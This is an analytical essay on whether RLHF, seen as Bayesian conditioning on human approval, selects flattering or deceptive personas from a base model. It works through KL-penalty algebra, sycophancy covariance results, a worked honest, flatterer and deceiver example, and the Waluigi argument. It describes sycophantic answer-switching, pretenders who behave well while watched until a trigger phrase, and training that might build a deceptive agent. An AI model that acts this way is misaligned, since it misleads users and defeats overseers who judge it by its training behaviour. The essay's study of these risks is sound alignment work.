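# Does training a language model on human approval select personas that seek approval?

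## How ratings turn a text predictor into an assistant

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that developers train in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. During fine-tuning, developers adjust the network until it responds to requests the way they want, and much of that adjustment is based on people's ratings of its responses. The best-known way to train on such ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

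A network that can predict all kinds of writing can also imitate all kinds of writers, including careful experts, flatterers and swindlers. If fine-tuning creates no new characters and only makes some of the existing ones more likely, the outcome depends on what it rewards. Which characters become more likely when fine-tuning rewards text that people approve of?

### What a base model learns

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not fine-tuned. Given some text, it outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result.

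This loop isn't designed to make the model answer people. In an example from Fortune (2022), a customer types "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old" into GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, and may get back more phrases of the same kind. That is a reasonable prediction, since such a sentence could easily come from a list of exercises.

A text predictor learns to represent characters because the next word often depends on who is writing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this by training a small network on 10,000 articles from an invented encyclopedia. Each article had one unnamed author, who believed a set of statements A, a conflicting set B, or everything in both. Of the new articles the network wrote, 31% fitted an A-author, 33% fitted a B-author, and 36% fitted only an author who believed both sets. The network's internal state partway through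 an article was enough to identify the author's type with 98% accuracy, although the training data had no authorship labels. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-articles, 89% of the output was A-type. The internal state held a usable record of who was probably writing, which helps predict the rest of the article, rather than a fixed commitment to A or B.

Predicting real text takes more than a list of beliefs. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) quotes a story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior post, unaware that David has been trying to get the same post for months, and David sends a lukewarm reference. To continue that story sensibly, a predictor has to track what Linda does not know and what David wants.

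Honesty is another trait of this kind. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans wrote TruthfulQA, a set of test questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. Andreas recounts that about 38% of a model's answers were true with an ordinary prompt. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had thought carefully, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions, so the difference must come from the kind of author each one implied. But 42% of the answers were still wrong with the professor prompt, and the experiment doesn't show how many of those errors were gaps in the model's knowledge and how many were popular mistakes that a better prompt would have removed.

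### One question, several characters

Suppose a user writes: "I've had a cold since Monday. Antibiotics will clear it up faster, won't they?" A base model might continue with a doctor's reply: "No. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics only act on bacteria." It could just as easily write the reply of someone eager to please: "Good thinking, and yes, they should have you back on your feet in no time." Or it might write the reply of an online seller who knows antibiotics don't work against viruses but wants to sell them anyway: "They will, and we can deliver tomorrow."

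The base model gives each possible continuation a probability that depends on the surrounding text. In a hospital leaflet, for example, the next words are more likely to sound like a doctor than a seller, and the reverse is true on a page of advertisements. A persona is a character with stable traits that the model can imitate, and its prior weight is the probability the base model gives it before any training on ratings.

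The flatterer and the seller give the same bad advice here, but the seller knows it is bad, and a single conversation may never reveal that. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a model playing a dishonest car dealer. If one buyer knows only the car's mileage and another knows only its age, a competent cheat lies to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, because neither can check. Someone who plays both buyers in turn will catch the lies, which a reader of only one conversation would probably miss.

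The main source of this vocabulary is *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. Its central distinction is between the model, which it calls the simulator, and the characters and scenes in the text the model produces, which it calls "simulacra". Janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern a student who fails an algebra exam but aren't to blame for the failure. Similarly, we can infer little from a wrong answer under one prompt about what the model would produce under another. The essay adds that a good predictor can simulate agents with any aims, including fraudsters, because its task is only to predict accurately. Pretraining makes the model's output realistic, so it often includes the kinds of mistakes real people make.

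Shanahan and colleagues turned this into an account of chatbots as role-play. They liken a language model to an improviser who has not yet settled on a part, rather than an actor who knows the part from a script. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't pick one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and each answer narrows the range of possible objects. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. On this account, a conversation likewise begins with many possible personas, and every line rules some of them out.

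### The steps of RLHF

Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by formatting the text as a dialogue between a user and a character, usually labelled "Assistant", and having the model write that character's lines. A base model can do this to some extent if the prompt opens with enough sample conversations. Marks and colleagues mention an early prompt at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that used fourteen. Fine-tuning makes the behaviour reliable. In this report, "the Assistant" means the persona whose replies the fine-tuned model produces.

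*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the method OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, which became the standard method. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This first step, called supervised fine-tuning, uses no ratings.

1. For each prompt the model produces several responses, between four and nine in this project.
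2. A contractor ranks them from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons.
3. The researchers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the comparisons. It reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. The gap between two responses' scores gives the odds that a contractor would prefer one to the other: equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of one point means a preference about 73% of the time.
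4. The language model then writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. No contractor rates anything at this stage.

A favourable rating counts as approval whether it comes from a person or from a reward model that stands in for one. The reward model only approximates human judgement. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose ratings they hadn't been trained on about 70% of the time. A language model trained to maximise such a score without constraint will drift towards text that the reward model overrates.

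The KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, limits how much reinforcement learning changes the model. It subtracts from each response's score β times the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the response has become since reinforcement learning began. A larger coefficient β keeps the model closer to its starting point. A response that has become ten times as likely loses 2.3β points. If β were 0.1, it would lose 0.23 points, a difference in reward that corresponds to contractors preferring one response to another only 56% of the time. When β is small, a slight preference among raters can therefore produce a large change in the model.

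In InstructGPT, the penalty measured distance from the model that had already learned from the contractors' written answers, not from raw GPT-3. Saying that ratings reweight "the base model" is therefore a simplification, because training on those answers had changed the personas' weights before any ratings were used.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. Selecting for approval therefore did not select for falsehood across the board. However, the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, and asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

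Developers have since changed this training process. *Direct preference optimisation* trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model (*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, 2026), and has become common for models whose weights are public. Under Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own output against written principles, which reduces the need for human labels. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining several reward signals for ChatGPT, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. Approval is now one training signal among several, and its weight varies between products.

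Sycophancy is a known side effect of training on human ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines it as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. In practice, this means agreeing with users or praising them at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 correctly names China as the largest rice producer of 2020. The user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", without offering evidence, and the Assistant apologises and changes its answer to India.

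### What conditioning means

One can describe all this training as conditioning, which in probability theory means revising a guess after learning something. Suppose a restaurant has a hundred waiters. Ninety are plain-spoken and will tell a guest that the fish is not at its best today, and ten are flatterers who praise whatever the guest picks. The plain-spoken waiters get a large tip from one table in five, and the flatterers from three in five. If a guest has left a large tip, we can use these numbers to revise our guess about which kind of waiter served the table.

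Before we learned of the tip, the chance that the waiter was a charmer was 10%. If every waiter serves one table, the charmers can expect six large tips between them and the plain-spoken waiters eighteen, so the chance is now six in twenty-four, or 25%. The waiter is still more likely to be plain-spoken, because there are so many more plain-spoken waiters. But if the same waiter had earned large tips at two tables in a row, he would be equally likely to be either.

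The tip changed the estimate of which waiter was working, not any waiter's behavior. That estimate depended on how common each kind of waiter was and how often each kind pleased the guests. For a language model, the corresponding quantities are a persona's prior weight and its approval rate, the share of its responses that raters approve. Conditioning on approval reweights the base model's responses by how likely each one is to win approval, so personas that tend to write responses that raters approve also gain weight. RLHF with a KL penalty is closely related mathematically, and the penalty coefficient β controls how strongly the ratings count.

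Researchers disagree about whether real fine-tuning works this way. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, suggested that the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. Marks and colleagues hold a related view about character, which they call the persona selection model. Others doubt that selection fully explains the result. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) describes RLHF as creating an agent with its own goals on top of the simulator. Shanahan and colleagues, whose account concerns base models, say it is unclear how far role-play still describes a model after reinforcement learning. The 2% figure doesn't settle the disagreement. So little training is unlikely to have taught GPT-3 much chemistry or French, but it might be enough to direct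 existing skills toward a new goal.

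## What exact conditioning does to a mixture of personas

If ratings only reweight the base model's responses, and training carries out the reweighting without error, then fine-tuning is pure selection and probability theory gives an exact answer for what happens to the personas. Whether fine-tuning is in fact pure selection is harder to settle. The exact answer depends on how many approvals count as evidence and on whether a single persona has to earn all of them.

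### The model that training aims at

Fix a prompt. Write b(y) for the probability that the base model gives to a response y, r(y) for that response's reward, and q(y) for its probability under the tuned model. RLHF with a KL penalty searches for the q that makes

J(q) = (average reward under q) − β · KL(q ‖ b)

as large as possible. KL(q ‖ b) is the average of ln[q(y)/b(y)] over responses drawn from q. It equals zero when the two models agree on every response, and it is positive otherwise.

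If developers dropped the penalty, the best q would put all its probability on whichever response scores highest. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from this collapse. A response that the base model treats as a one-in-a-billion oddity would win outright on a sliver of extra reward, so the base model's sense of what is likely would count for almost nothing. With the penalty in place, they show, the best q is instead

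t(y) = b(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of b(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version that keeps β in. Take logarithms of the formula for t and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln[t(y)/b(y)] + β ln Z. Now put that expression in place of r in J. The terms in b cancel and leave

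J(q) = β ln Z − β · KL(q ‖ t).

The term β ln Z does not depend on q. The KL term lowers the total unless q equals t, where it is zero, so t is the unique optimum.

A developer who picks a reward and a value of β has therefore picked a target distribution, which training tries to reach. Korbak and colleagues stress that the target may fail to capture what people want, or training may fail to reach it. Critics who say that even perfect conditioning favours flatterers are objecting to the target. Assuming perfect training turns out to weaken their objection, although it seems not to.

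### One approval, or twenty

The simplest way to condition on approval is to sample responses from the base model and discard those a rater rejects, which requires no training. Suppose we ask the base model 1,000 times whether antibiotics will shorten a cold, and it gives the doctor's reply 750 times and the eager-to-please reply 250 times. If raters approve 60% of the doctor's replies and 90% of the eager-to-please ones, 450 and 225 remain, so the doctor's share falls from three quarters to two thirds.

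The formula for t does the same thing if we choose the right reward. Let a(y) be the probability that a rater approves response y, and set r(y) = β ln a(y). Then e^(r(y)/β) is just a(y), and

t(y) = b(y) · a(y) / Z,

with Z now equal to the overall chance that a response from the base model wins approval. This is Bayes' rule, and t is the base model conditioned on one approval.

In their appendix, Korbak and colleagues set β to 1 and read e^r as a probability, which amounts to the reward r(y) = ln a(y). If a developer keeps that reward and lowers β, the formula multiplies each response's probability by a(y) raised to the power 1/β. When β is 1/20, the power is 20, which corresponds to showing every response to twenty independent raters and keeping only those that all twenty approve. Lowering β therefore makes the evidence stronger. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the two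 extremes, in which a model trained with a weak penalty treats the feedback as "absolute truth" and one trained with a strong penalty updates modestly.

In a real reward model, the difference between two responses' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first to the second, though neither score is itself the logarithm of an approval probability. Exact training with β = 1 multiplies the relative weight of the two responses by those odds once, and training with β = 0.05 multiplies it by them twenty times. The rest of the algebra is the same, except that scores have no upper limit, whereas approval can't exceed 100%.

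### From responses to personas

Nothing so far mentions characters. To bring them in, we need to write the base model as a mixture. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, do this for human dialogue. They treat the next remark in a conversation as the outcome of two draws: first a speaker, with beliefs, moods and goals that the text so far makes more or less likely, and then something that speaker would write. A base model that has learned its training text well approximates the same mixture. With a handful of personas,

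b(y) = w₁ · b₁(y) + w₂ · b₂(y) + …

Here w₁ is the prior weight of persona 1 on this prompt, and b₁(y) is the probability that persona 1 writes y. The weights depend on the prompt, as in the examples of the hospital leaflet and the page of advertisements.

Multiply both sides by e^(r(y)/β), divide by Z, and collect the terms that belong to persona k. Its new weight is

w_k · M_k / Z, where M_k is the average of e^(r(y)/β) over persona k's own responses.

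When the reward encodes one approval, M_k is the persona's approval rate, and the calculation is the same as for the waiters and their tips. For other rewards, M_k replaces the approval rate in that calculation.

Conditioning also changes how each persona responds, even if the persona's weight in the mixture doesn't fall. Persona k now gives response y with probability b_k(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / M_k, so it shifts towards the responses it already gave that raters liked. An honest doctor who sometimes delivers bad news bluntly and sometimes kindly will do it kindly more often if raters prefer that. If the doctor also sometimes changes the subject instead of answering directly, and raters prefer the change of subject, that will become more common too, making the doctor less forthright.

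This algebra can't show that personas are the units training acts on, because it holds for any way of splitting the base model into parts. If we divided responses by whether they begin with a vowel, the "vowel persona" would gain or lose weight according to the same formula. Showing that personas are the units requires evidence that when training changes a character's behaviour in one situation, the character's other behaviour changes too.

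### How far a trait can move

Researchers can't observe personas directly, but they can score responses for a trait, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens to such a score. Their symbol β is the inverse of the penalty coefficient, so strong training means a large β for them and a small one in the formulas above. Let g(y) measure how far response y shows the trait. Their Theorem 1, with the coefficient turned back over, is

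(average of g after training) − (average of g before) = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance over responses from the base model. It follows in a line from the formula for t. The new average of g is the base model's average of g · e^(r/β), divided by Z, and Z is itself the base model's average of e^(r/β). The trait becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur in responses with a large e^(r/β). Nobody needs to reward it on purpose.

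For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the covariance simplifies. If the base model shows the trait with probability p, Corollary 2 puts the change in p at

p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z,

where M₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over responses with the trait, M₀ is the average over responses without it, and Z = pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base model is equally likely to agree with a mistake or not, and it approaches zero as either outcome becomes certain. Suppose M₁ is twice M₀. If the base model agrees with a mistake half the time, conditioning raises that to two thirds, an increase of 17 percentage points. If it agrees 1% of the time, the increase is one point. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base model is effectively protected if it is confident in its own knowledge regardless of what the user believes.

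That is right for modest updates, but they put it too strongly. Training multiplies the odds of the trait by M₁/M₀ whatever p is, and the formula doesn't cap that ratio. If M₁ were a thousand times M₀, the one-in-a-hundred trait would end up in 91% of responses. Only a starting probability of exactly zero guarantees that training can't make the trait more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found the same limit in a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, where a trait that no answer shows can't become more or less common, however strongly it would have correlated with the reward.

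Soubki and colleagues also derive the covariance without assuming that training ever reaches t. They show that for any single training step, the change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with the factor by which the step multiplied each response's probability. Biologists call this the Price equation and use it to describe how selection for one feature of an animal also changes other features.

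When the update is weak, the rewards affect the size of the shift only through their averages. The shift is roughly p(1 − p)/β times the difference in average reward between responses with the trait and responses without it. If the trait is agreement with a user's false belief, that difference is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting, which is called the reward tilt. Shapira and colleagues found a positive tilt on about 30–40% of the prompts they tested.

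When updates are stronger, average reward can fail to predict which behaviour spreads. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing response earns a reward of 1, while correcting responses usually earn 0 and occasionally earn much more. If one correction in ten earns 3 and the rest earn 0, the average reward for correcting is 0.3, so the tilt favours agreement. With β = 2, M₁ is 1.65 and M₀ is 1.35, and agreement becomes more common. With β = 1, M₁ is 2.72 and M₀ is 2.91, and agreement becomes less common. Lowering β gives more weight to the highest rewards in each group, so a few excellent corrections can outweigh many mediocre ones. Under heavy optimisation, an honest persona's prospects therefore depend much more on the best-received honest answers it can write than on its typical answers.

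The same holds for best-of-N sampling, in which a program draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues derive a covariance for this method too, replacing the exponential with the response's rank among the base model's outputs. Best-of-N sampling involves no training, so their formula describes it exactly.

### A worked example

This example uses three personas and invented numbers. The honest one starts with a weight of 0.90 and wins approval for 80% of its responses. A flatterer starts with 0.09 and wins approval for 95%. A deceiver, who knows the truth and hides it when that gains approval, starts with 0.01 and wins approval for 99%.

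Conditioning on one approval multiplies each persona's weight by its approval rate, which gives 0.720, 0.0855 and 0.0099. Dividing by their sum, 0.8154, gives new weights of 88%, 10.5% and 1.2%. The weights change little because the flatterer's advantage in approval is small compared with the honest persona's starting weight, which was ten times the flatterer's.

Now suppose the model draws one persona, answers a series of prompts as that persona, and we keep the persona only if every answer wins approval. If the approvals are independent for a given persona, each persona's weight is multiplied by its approval rate once for every answer.

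| Approvals required | Honest | Flatterer | Deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 88% | 10.5% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 20% | 63% | 16% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 53% | 47% |
| 100 | below 0.001% | 13% | 87% |

Each approval multiplies the flatterer's odds against the honest persona by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. The honest persona starts out ten times as likely as the flatterer, so the flatterer overtakes it at the 14th approval. The deceiver overtakes the honest persona at the 22nd approval, but it gains only about 4% per approval on the flatterer and doesn't overtake it until the 54th.

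In general, persona A, with the higher approval rate, matches persona B's weight after ln(B's starting weight / A's starting weight) / ln(A's rate / B's rate) approvals. This number grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of starting weights. If the approvals go on long enough, the persona with the highest approval rate ends up with the most weight, whatever its starting weight, as long as that was above zero. For an actual Assistant, the result depends on how far along the table training goes.

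### How strong real updates are

If training reached its target, β would answer that. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, ran most of their experiments with β = 0.005 on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They had rescaled the rewards so that one unit equalled 2.16 points of raw score. Suppose the reward model gives one response a 51% chance of beating another. By the formula for t, training would make that response about 40 times as likely relative to the other, which is the effect of applying the 51 to 49 odds 93 times. This training would therefore belong near the bottom of the table.

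In practice, training stopped short of the exact optimum. Wang and colleagues edited a reward model so that it gave more or less reward for features such as headers and bullet points. They used the covariance in samples taken before training to forecast how each feature would change, then carried out 54 training runs. Twenty of the forecasts predicted the same direction of change for every starting model, and all twenty were right about the direction. For headers, bullet points and length, the forecasts accounted for 82% of the change. But after 200 steps these features had moved by only 41 to 49 times the covariance, whereas the exact optimum implies 1/β, or 200 times.

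Longer runs at several values of β plateaued at about half the exact level. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training procedure adds its own hidden penalty. They estimate it at 0.0065 in one experiment and 0.0029 in another, though it disappeared when an edit lowered a feature's reward instead of raising it. Adding 0.0065 to β cuts the 93 repetitions to about 40, which is still far more than one and, for the invented personas, would be far past the 14th approval.

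These runs measured formatting and length in one small model, so they are evidence about the formula, not about honesty. They also show that β alone doesn't determine the strength of an update. Early in training, the features moved at the same speed whatever β was, so the number of steps mattered more than the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* similarly argues that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance.

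Shapira and colleagues call exact optimisation an idealisation because developers have limited comparisons, computing power and network size. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't yet explain some regularities in real training, such as reward rising roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. Errors like these in how strongly training conditions on approval don't help the honest persona much, because they move training up or down the table without changing which personas gain from further approvals.

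### One persona for all prompts, or one for each

The table assumes that a single persona answers every prompt and survives only if all its answers win approval. Exactness doesn't guarantee this. In the target t, each prompt has its own base probabilities, rewards and Z, and the formula for one prompt doesn't depend on any other prompt. This is why Wang and colleagues compute their covariances within each prompt.

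An example without the shared persona shows how much this matters. The honest persona's average approval is still 80%, but raters now always approve the truth on 80% of prompts and never approve it on the rest, where the truth might be that a business plan won't work. Every response from the flatterer still has a 95% chance of approval, and every response from the deceiver has a 99% chance. We then divide β by 20 on each prompt separately, which raises each response's approval probability to the 20th power.

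On prompts where the truth is welcome, the honest persona's approval probability is 1, and raising 1 to the 20th power leaves it unchanged. Its weight therefore stays at 0.90 before normalising, while the flatterer's drops to 0.032 and the deceiver's to 0.008. After normalising, the honest persona has about 96% of the weight. On prompts where the truth is unwelcome, it has none, and the flatterer and the deceiver split the weight roughly 80 to 20. Averaged over all prompts, the honest persona has 77%, compared with 20% in the table.

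Stronger conditioning doesn't change the pattern. At a power of 100, the honest persona has more than 99% of the weight on prompts where truth is welcome. The deceiver dominates the pooled calculation at that power, but it gets almost no weight on these prompts, because its approval rate there is 99% and the honest persona's is 100%.

The resulting model tells people the truth when they like it and misleads them when they don't, which is when they most need honesty. Tested on a range of prompts, it would look like a character that is honest only when honesty wins approval, although the mixture contained no such character. But the damage is limited to the prompts where raters reward dishonesty. If raters dislike bad news about business plans, the model's answers about chemistry don't change. In the pooled calculation, by contrast, flattery that wins approval on some prompts raises the flatterer's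 weight on all of them, including those no rater saw.

So the claim that approval selects a flattering Assistant holds only if updates are strong and evidence carries over from prompt to prompt. Under exact conditioning, evidence carries over in one situation, when a "response" is a whole conversation of twenty replies by the same persona and the reward is the sum of β ln a(y) over the replies. Each persona's multiplier is then the product of twenty approval probabilities, which reproduces the table as long as the approvals are independent. Training on long conversations with ratings throughout therefore pools evidence within each conversation, even under exact conditioning.

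Any pooling between conversations has to come from the network, because training carried out exactly on separate prompts would not push it to settle on one persona for all of them. The same parameters produce every response, so a developer can't adjust a model's response to one prompt and leave all the others untouched. Korbak and colleagues note that the target may lie outside the set of distributions that a network can represent. For a prompt that never appears in training, the objective specifies no target, so the response depends entirely on how the network generalises.

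Soubki and colleagues found that a habit rewarded on some prompts carried over to prompts where it was not rewarded. They trained half-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice arithmetic in which each prompt included somebody's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly, so following a wrong suggestion earned nothing. Exact conditioning on each prompt would have eliminated the habit of following suggestions wherever they were wrong. Yet after training, the models whose training suggestions were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion on a fixed set of test questions. Copying may have been easier for such small models to learn than arithmetic. The models also may have learned only this one habit, without the rest of a flatterer's character.

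According to Kang and colleagues, the speaker's personality hardly depends on the context any more after instruction tuning, and most of the variety in the base model's voices is gone. This description fits pooling, but approval may not be the cause, because developers deliberately train for a consistent voice. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements might show how much of the uniformity comes from approval.

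## The argument that approval favours flatterers and deceivers

Critics of RLHF have made this argument in pieces, across papers, essays and comment threads. Put together, it has six premises:

1. The base model gives some weight to flatterers and deceivers.
2. Training on ratings works by reweighting personas that the base model already contains.
3. A rating depends on how a response looks to the rater, not on whether it is true or why the persona gave it.
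4. Across the training prompts, flatterers and deceivers win more approval than honest personas.
5. A persona that gains weight on the prompts where it does well also gains weight on other prompts.
6. The updates are strong enough to overcome the honest personas' larger starting weight.

If all six premises hold, the mixture formula implies that the Assistant will probably be a flatterer or a deceiver. Premise 3 describes the set-up, and it fails only where developers replace opinion with a check, such as running the code that a model wrote. The other five are empirical. Hardly anyone disputes the first, because the internet has plenty of flatterers and swindlers for a base model to learn from. The published versions of the argument mostly concern what ratings can't reveal and whether training merely reweights existing personas.

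### What a reward leaves open

In *Interactions with other approaches*, one of a series of posts based on *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues point out that choosing a reward doesn't determine what the model ends up conditioned on. If developers reward helpfulness, the trained model might produce the text it would predict from a very helpful AI or from an AI pretending to be helpful, since both would score well. In their other example, a model rewarded for images that people find beautiful could learn to aim for beauty, for the particular rater's taste, or for whatever a sycophantic human who wants the rater's approval would produce.

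Developers can condition on a response winning approval, but not on whether it deserves approval. *Conditioning Predictive Models* borrows an example in which a camera watches a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the picture may look the same as if the diamond were still there, so conditioning on "the camera shows a diamond" doesn't rule out the thief. In the same way, conditioning on a high rating doesn't rule out a response that didn't deserve it.

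A predictive model fills this gap by inferring the likely causes of an observation. In the paper's example, a model is conditioned on Evan Hubinger moving out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he was going home to his family, but one trained on the fact that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake. Similarly, expertise is a good explanation for a high rating from a rater who knows the subject well, but eagerness to please is a better one when the rater holds a mistaken belief and the response agrees with it.

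This shows only that a reward for helpfulness is compatible with a deceiver, not that it makes one likely. As with the waiters, the likelihood depends on the starting weights and the approval rates.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest two ways to make the result more predictable. Developers could ask raters for the probability that a response has some plain yes-or-no property, and use the logarithm of the answer as the reward. Failing that, they could put bounds on the reward, which limits how far training can move the model by an amount that depends on β. If rewards run from 0 to 1, exact training with β = 1 can multiply one persona's odds against another by at most 2.7. With β = 0.05 the limit is about 485 million. A reader of the post guessed that penalties in practice are weak enough to resemble showing the model each example 50 times, which is within the range of 40 to 93 implied by the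 experiments of Wang and colleagues. Asking raters for probabilities also doesn't prevent a deceiver from fooling them about whether an answer is true.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* also calls premise 2 the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" and considers it plausible but uncertain. It describes two ways the hypothesis could fail. The first involves the machinery for predicting how people plan, which a network acquires in pretraining. RLHF might begin by making the network predict a very helpful person, then strip away everything except this planning machinery and use it to choose responses directly. The second arises because a fine-tuned network has to store the condition in its parameters, whereas a prompt supplies its own. A full description of the right kind of helpfulness could take more space to store than a simple goal plus the ability to work out what earns reward on each prompt.

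In both cases, training would build a deceptive agent instead of selecting one from the base model's characters, and an honest persona's larger starting weight would offer less protection. The paper's suggested safeguards are a KL penalty and mixing ordinary pretraining into RLHF, so that the network has to stay good at prediction in general.

### A character that feigns good behaviour

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a 2023 essay, uses "luigi" for a persona that sincerely has the trait developers want and "waluigi" for one that has the opposite trait and may pretend otherwise. The names come from the Nintendo character Luigi and his mean-spirited counterpart.

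The essay's example is a chatbot called Bob, whose prompt has him declare that croissants are terrible. Bob may mean it, or he may be a secret croissant lover in a story about a breakfast tyranny, telling the police what they want to hear. The essay gives several reasons why a base model would assign the second reading a non-negligible probability. Characters often break the rules that a story sets up, and a forum that bans a topic is probably one where people keep raising it. Also, although it takes a lot of information to describe a character's traits, it takes very little more to reverse them.

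The essay then claims that behaviour can rule out a sincere character but not a pretender. A sincere croissant hater never praises croissants, so a single word of praise rules him out. Someone pretending to hate them may praise or condemn them as it suits him, so neither response rules him out. The essay concludes that a long enough conversation will end with the model playing the pretender.

A commenter showed that this doesn't follow. Suppose the sincere character always writes "A", the pretender writes "A" or "B" with equal probability, and the two start out equally likely. Each "A" doubles the odds in favour of sincerity. However long the conversation runs, the chance of seeing a "B" never exceeds 50%, the pretender's starting probability. Good behaviour is therefore evidence too, though each instance is weak evidence, whereas a single lapse is conclusive.

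Others answered that a real model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If it sees just the last ten letters, the odds for sincerity can't rise above 1,024 to 1. The pretender therefore keeps a weight of at least 1 in 1,025, which produces a "B" at least once in every 2,050 letters on average. If a pretender who has shown himself never goes back, the switch will happen eventually. The essay's author agreed that limited memory favours pretenders but withdrew the claim that the switch is inevitable, because a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

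The author also argued that training would already have removed pretenders who slip half the time, leaving those who stay in character until a particular phrase triggers them. Good behaviour is no evidence against these pretenders, because they produce it just as often as the sincere character does. The essay's argument about RLHF rests on characters like these, who know that someone is watching and give the approved answers, so the ratings don't remove them.

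### Surviving approval and gaining from it

According to the essay, RLHF fails to eliminate deceivers and may also be making chatbots worse. These claims need separate arguments. The first is that training on approval doesn't remove deceivers whose rated behaviour matches the honest persona's. The second is that it makes deceivers more common relative to honest personas, because deceivers earn better ratings.

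The survival claim follows from the mixture formula. If two personas have the same response probabilities on every rated prompt, training multiplies their weights by the same factor. So odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the honest persona stay at 90 to 1, however many ratings developers collect and however small they make β.

Such a deceiver's share of the total can still grow. One participant in the discussion imagined a model that starts with a third of its weight on the honest Luigi, a third on the deceptive Waluigi and a third on Bowser, an open villain. Ratings eliminate Bowser, leaving Luigi and Waluigi with half each. Both have gained 17 percentage points, so Waluigi still has no more weight than Luigi. The claim that RLHF selects for deceivers is true if it means only that their share grows, but in that sense RLHF selects equally for honesty.

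Another commenter raised the main objection to the promotion claim. A character who behaves perfectly during training and rants about toaster ovens afterwards would also get excellent ratings, yet nobody expects RLHF to produce such a chatbot. If the rant never appears in training, the ratings give that character no advantage over an ordinary honest one. Anyone who thinks deceivers are different needs to identify a causal path by which training strengthens them more than honest characters.

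I think this defeats the promotion claim as the essay presents it, but not the survival claim, since ratings wouldn't remove the toaster-oven character either. That character seems harmless because a base model would hardly ever predict such a person. People who pretend to be honest are far more common in stories and in life, so how worrying the survival claim is depends on how much probability the base model gives to perfect mimics.

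If no rated response displays a model's disposition to deceive people after deployment, ratings can't directly promote or remove that disposition. The same is true of the trait that no answer shows in the toy model of Soubki and colleagues. In a real network, however, the same parameters produce every response, so ratings may still change the disposition indirectly.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that doing well in training can't decide between rival predictions about an AI's motives. Some researchers predict that advanced AIs will pursue reward, others that they will have a collection of context-dependent habits, and others that they will have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each group can argue that an AI with the motives it predicts would do well in training. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that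 identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. It adds that the behavioral selection model omits what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own motives, which is an important influence.

### How deception could earn better ratings

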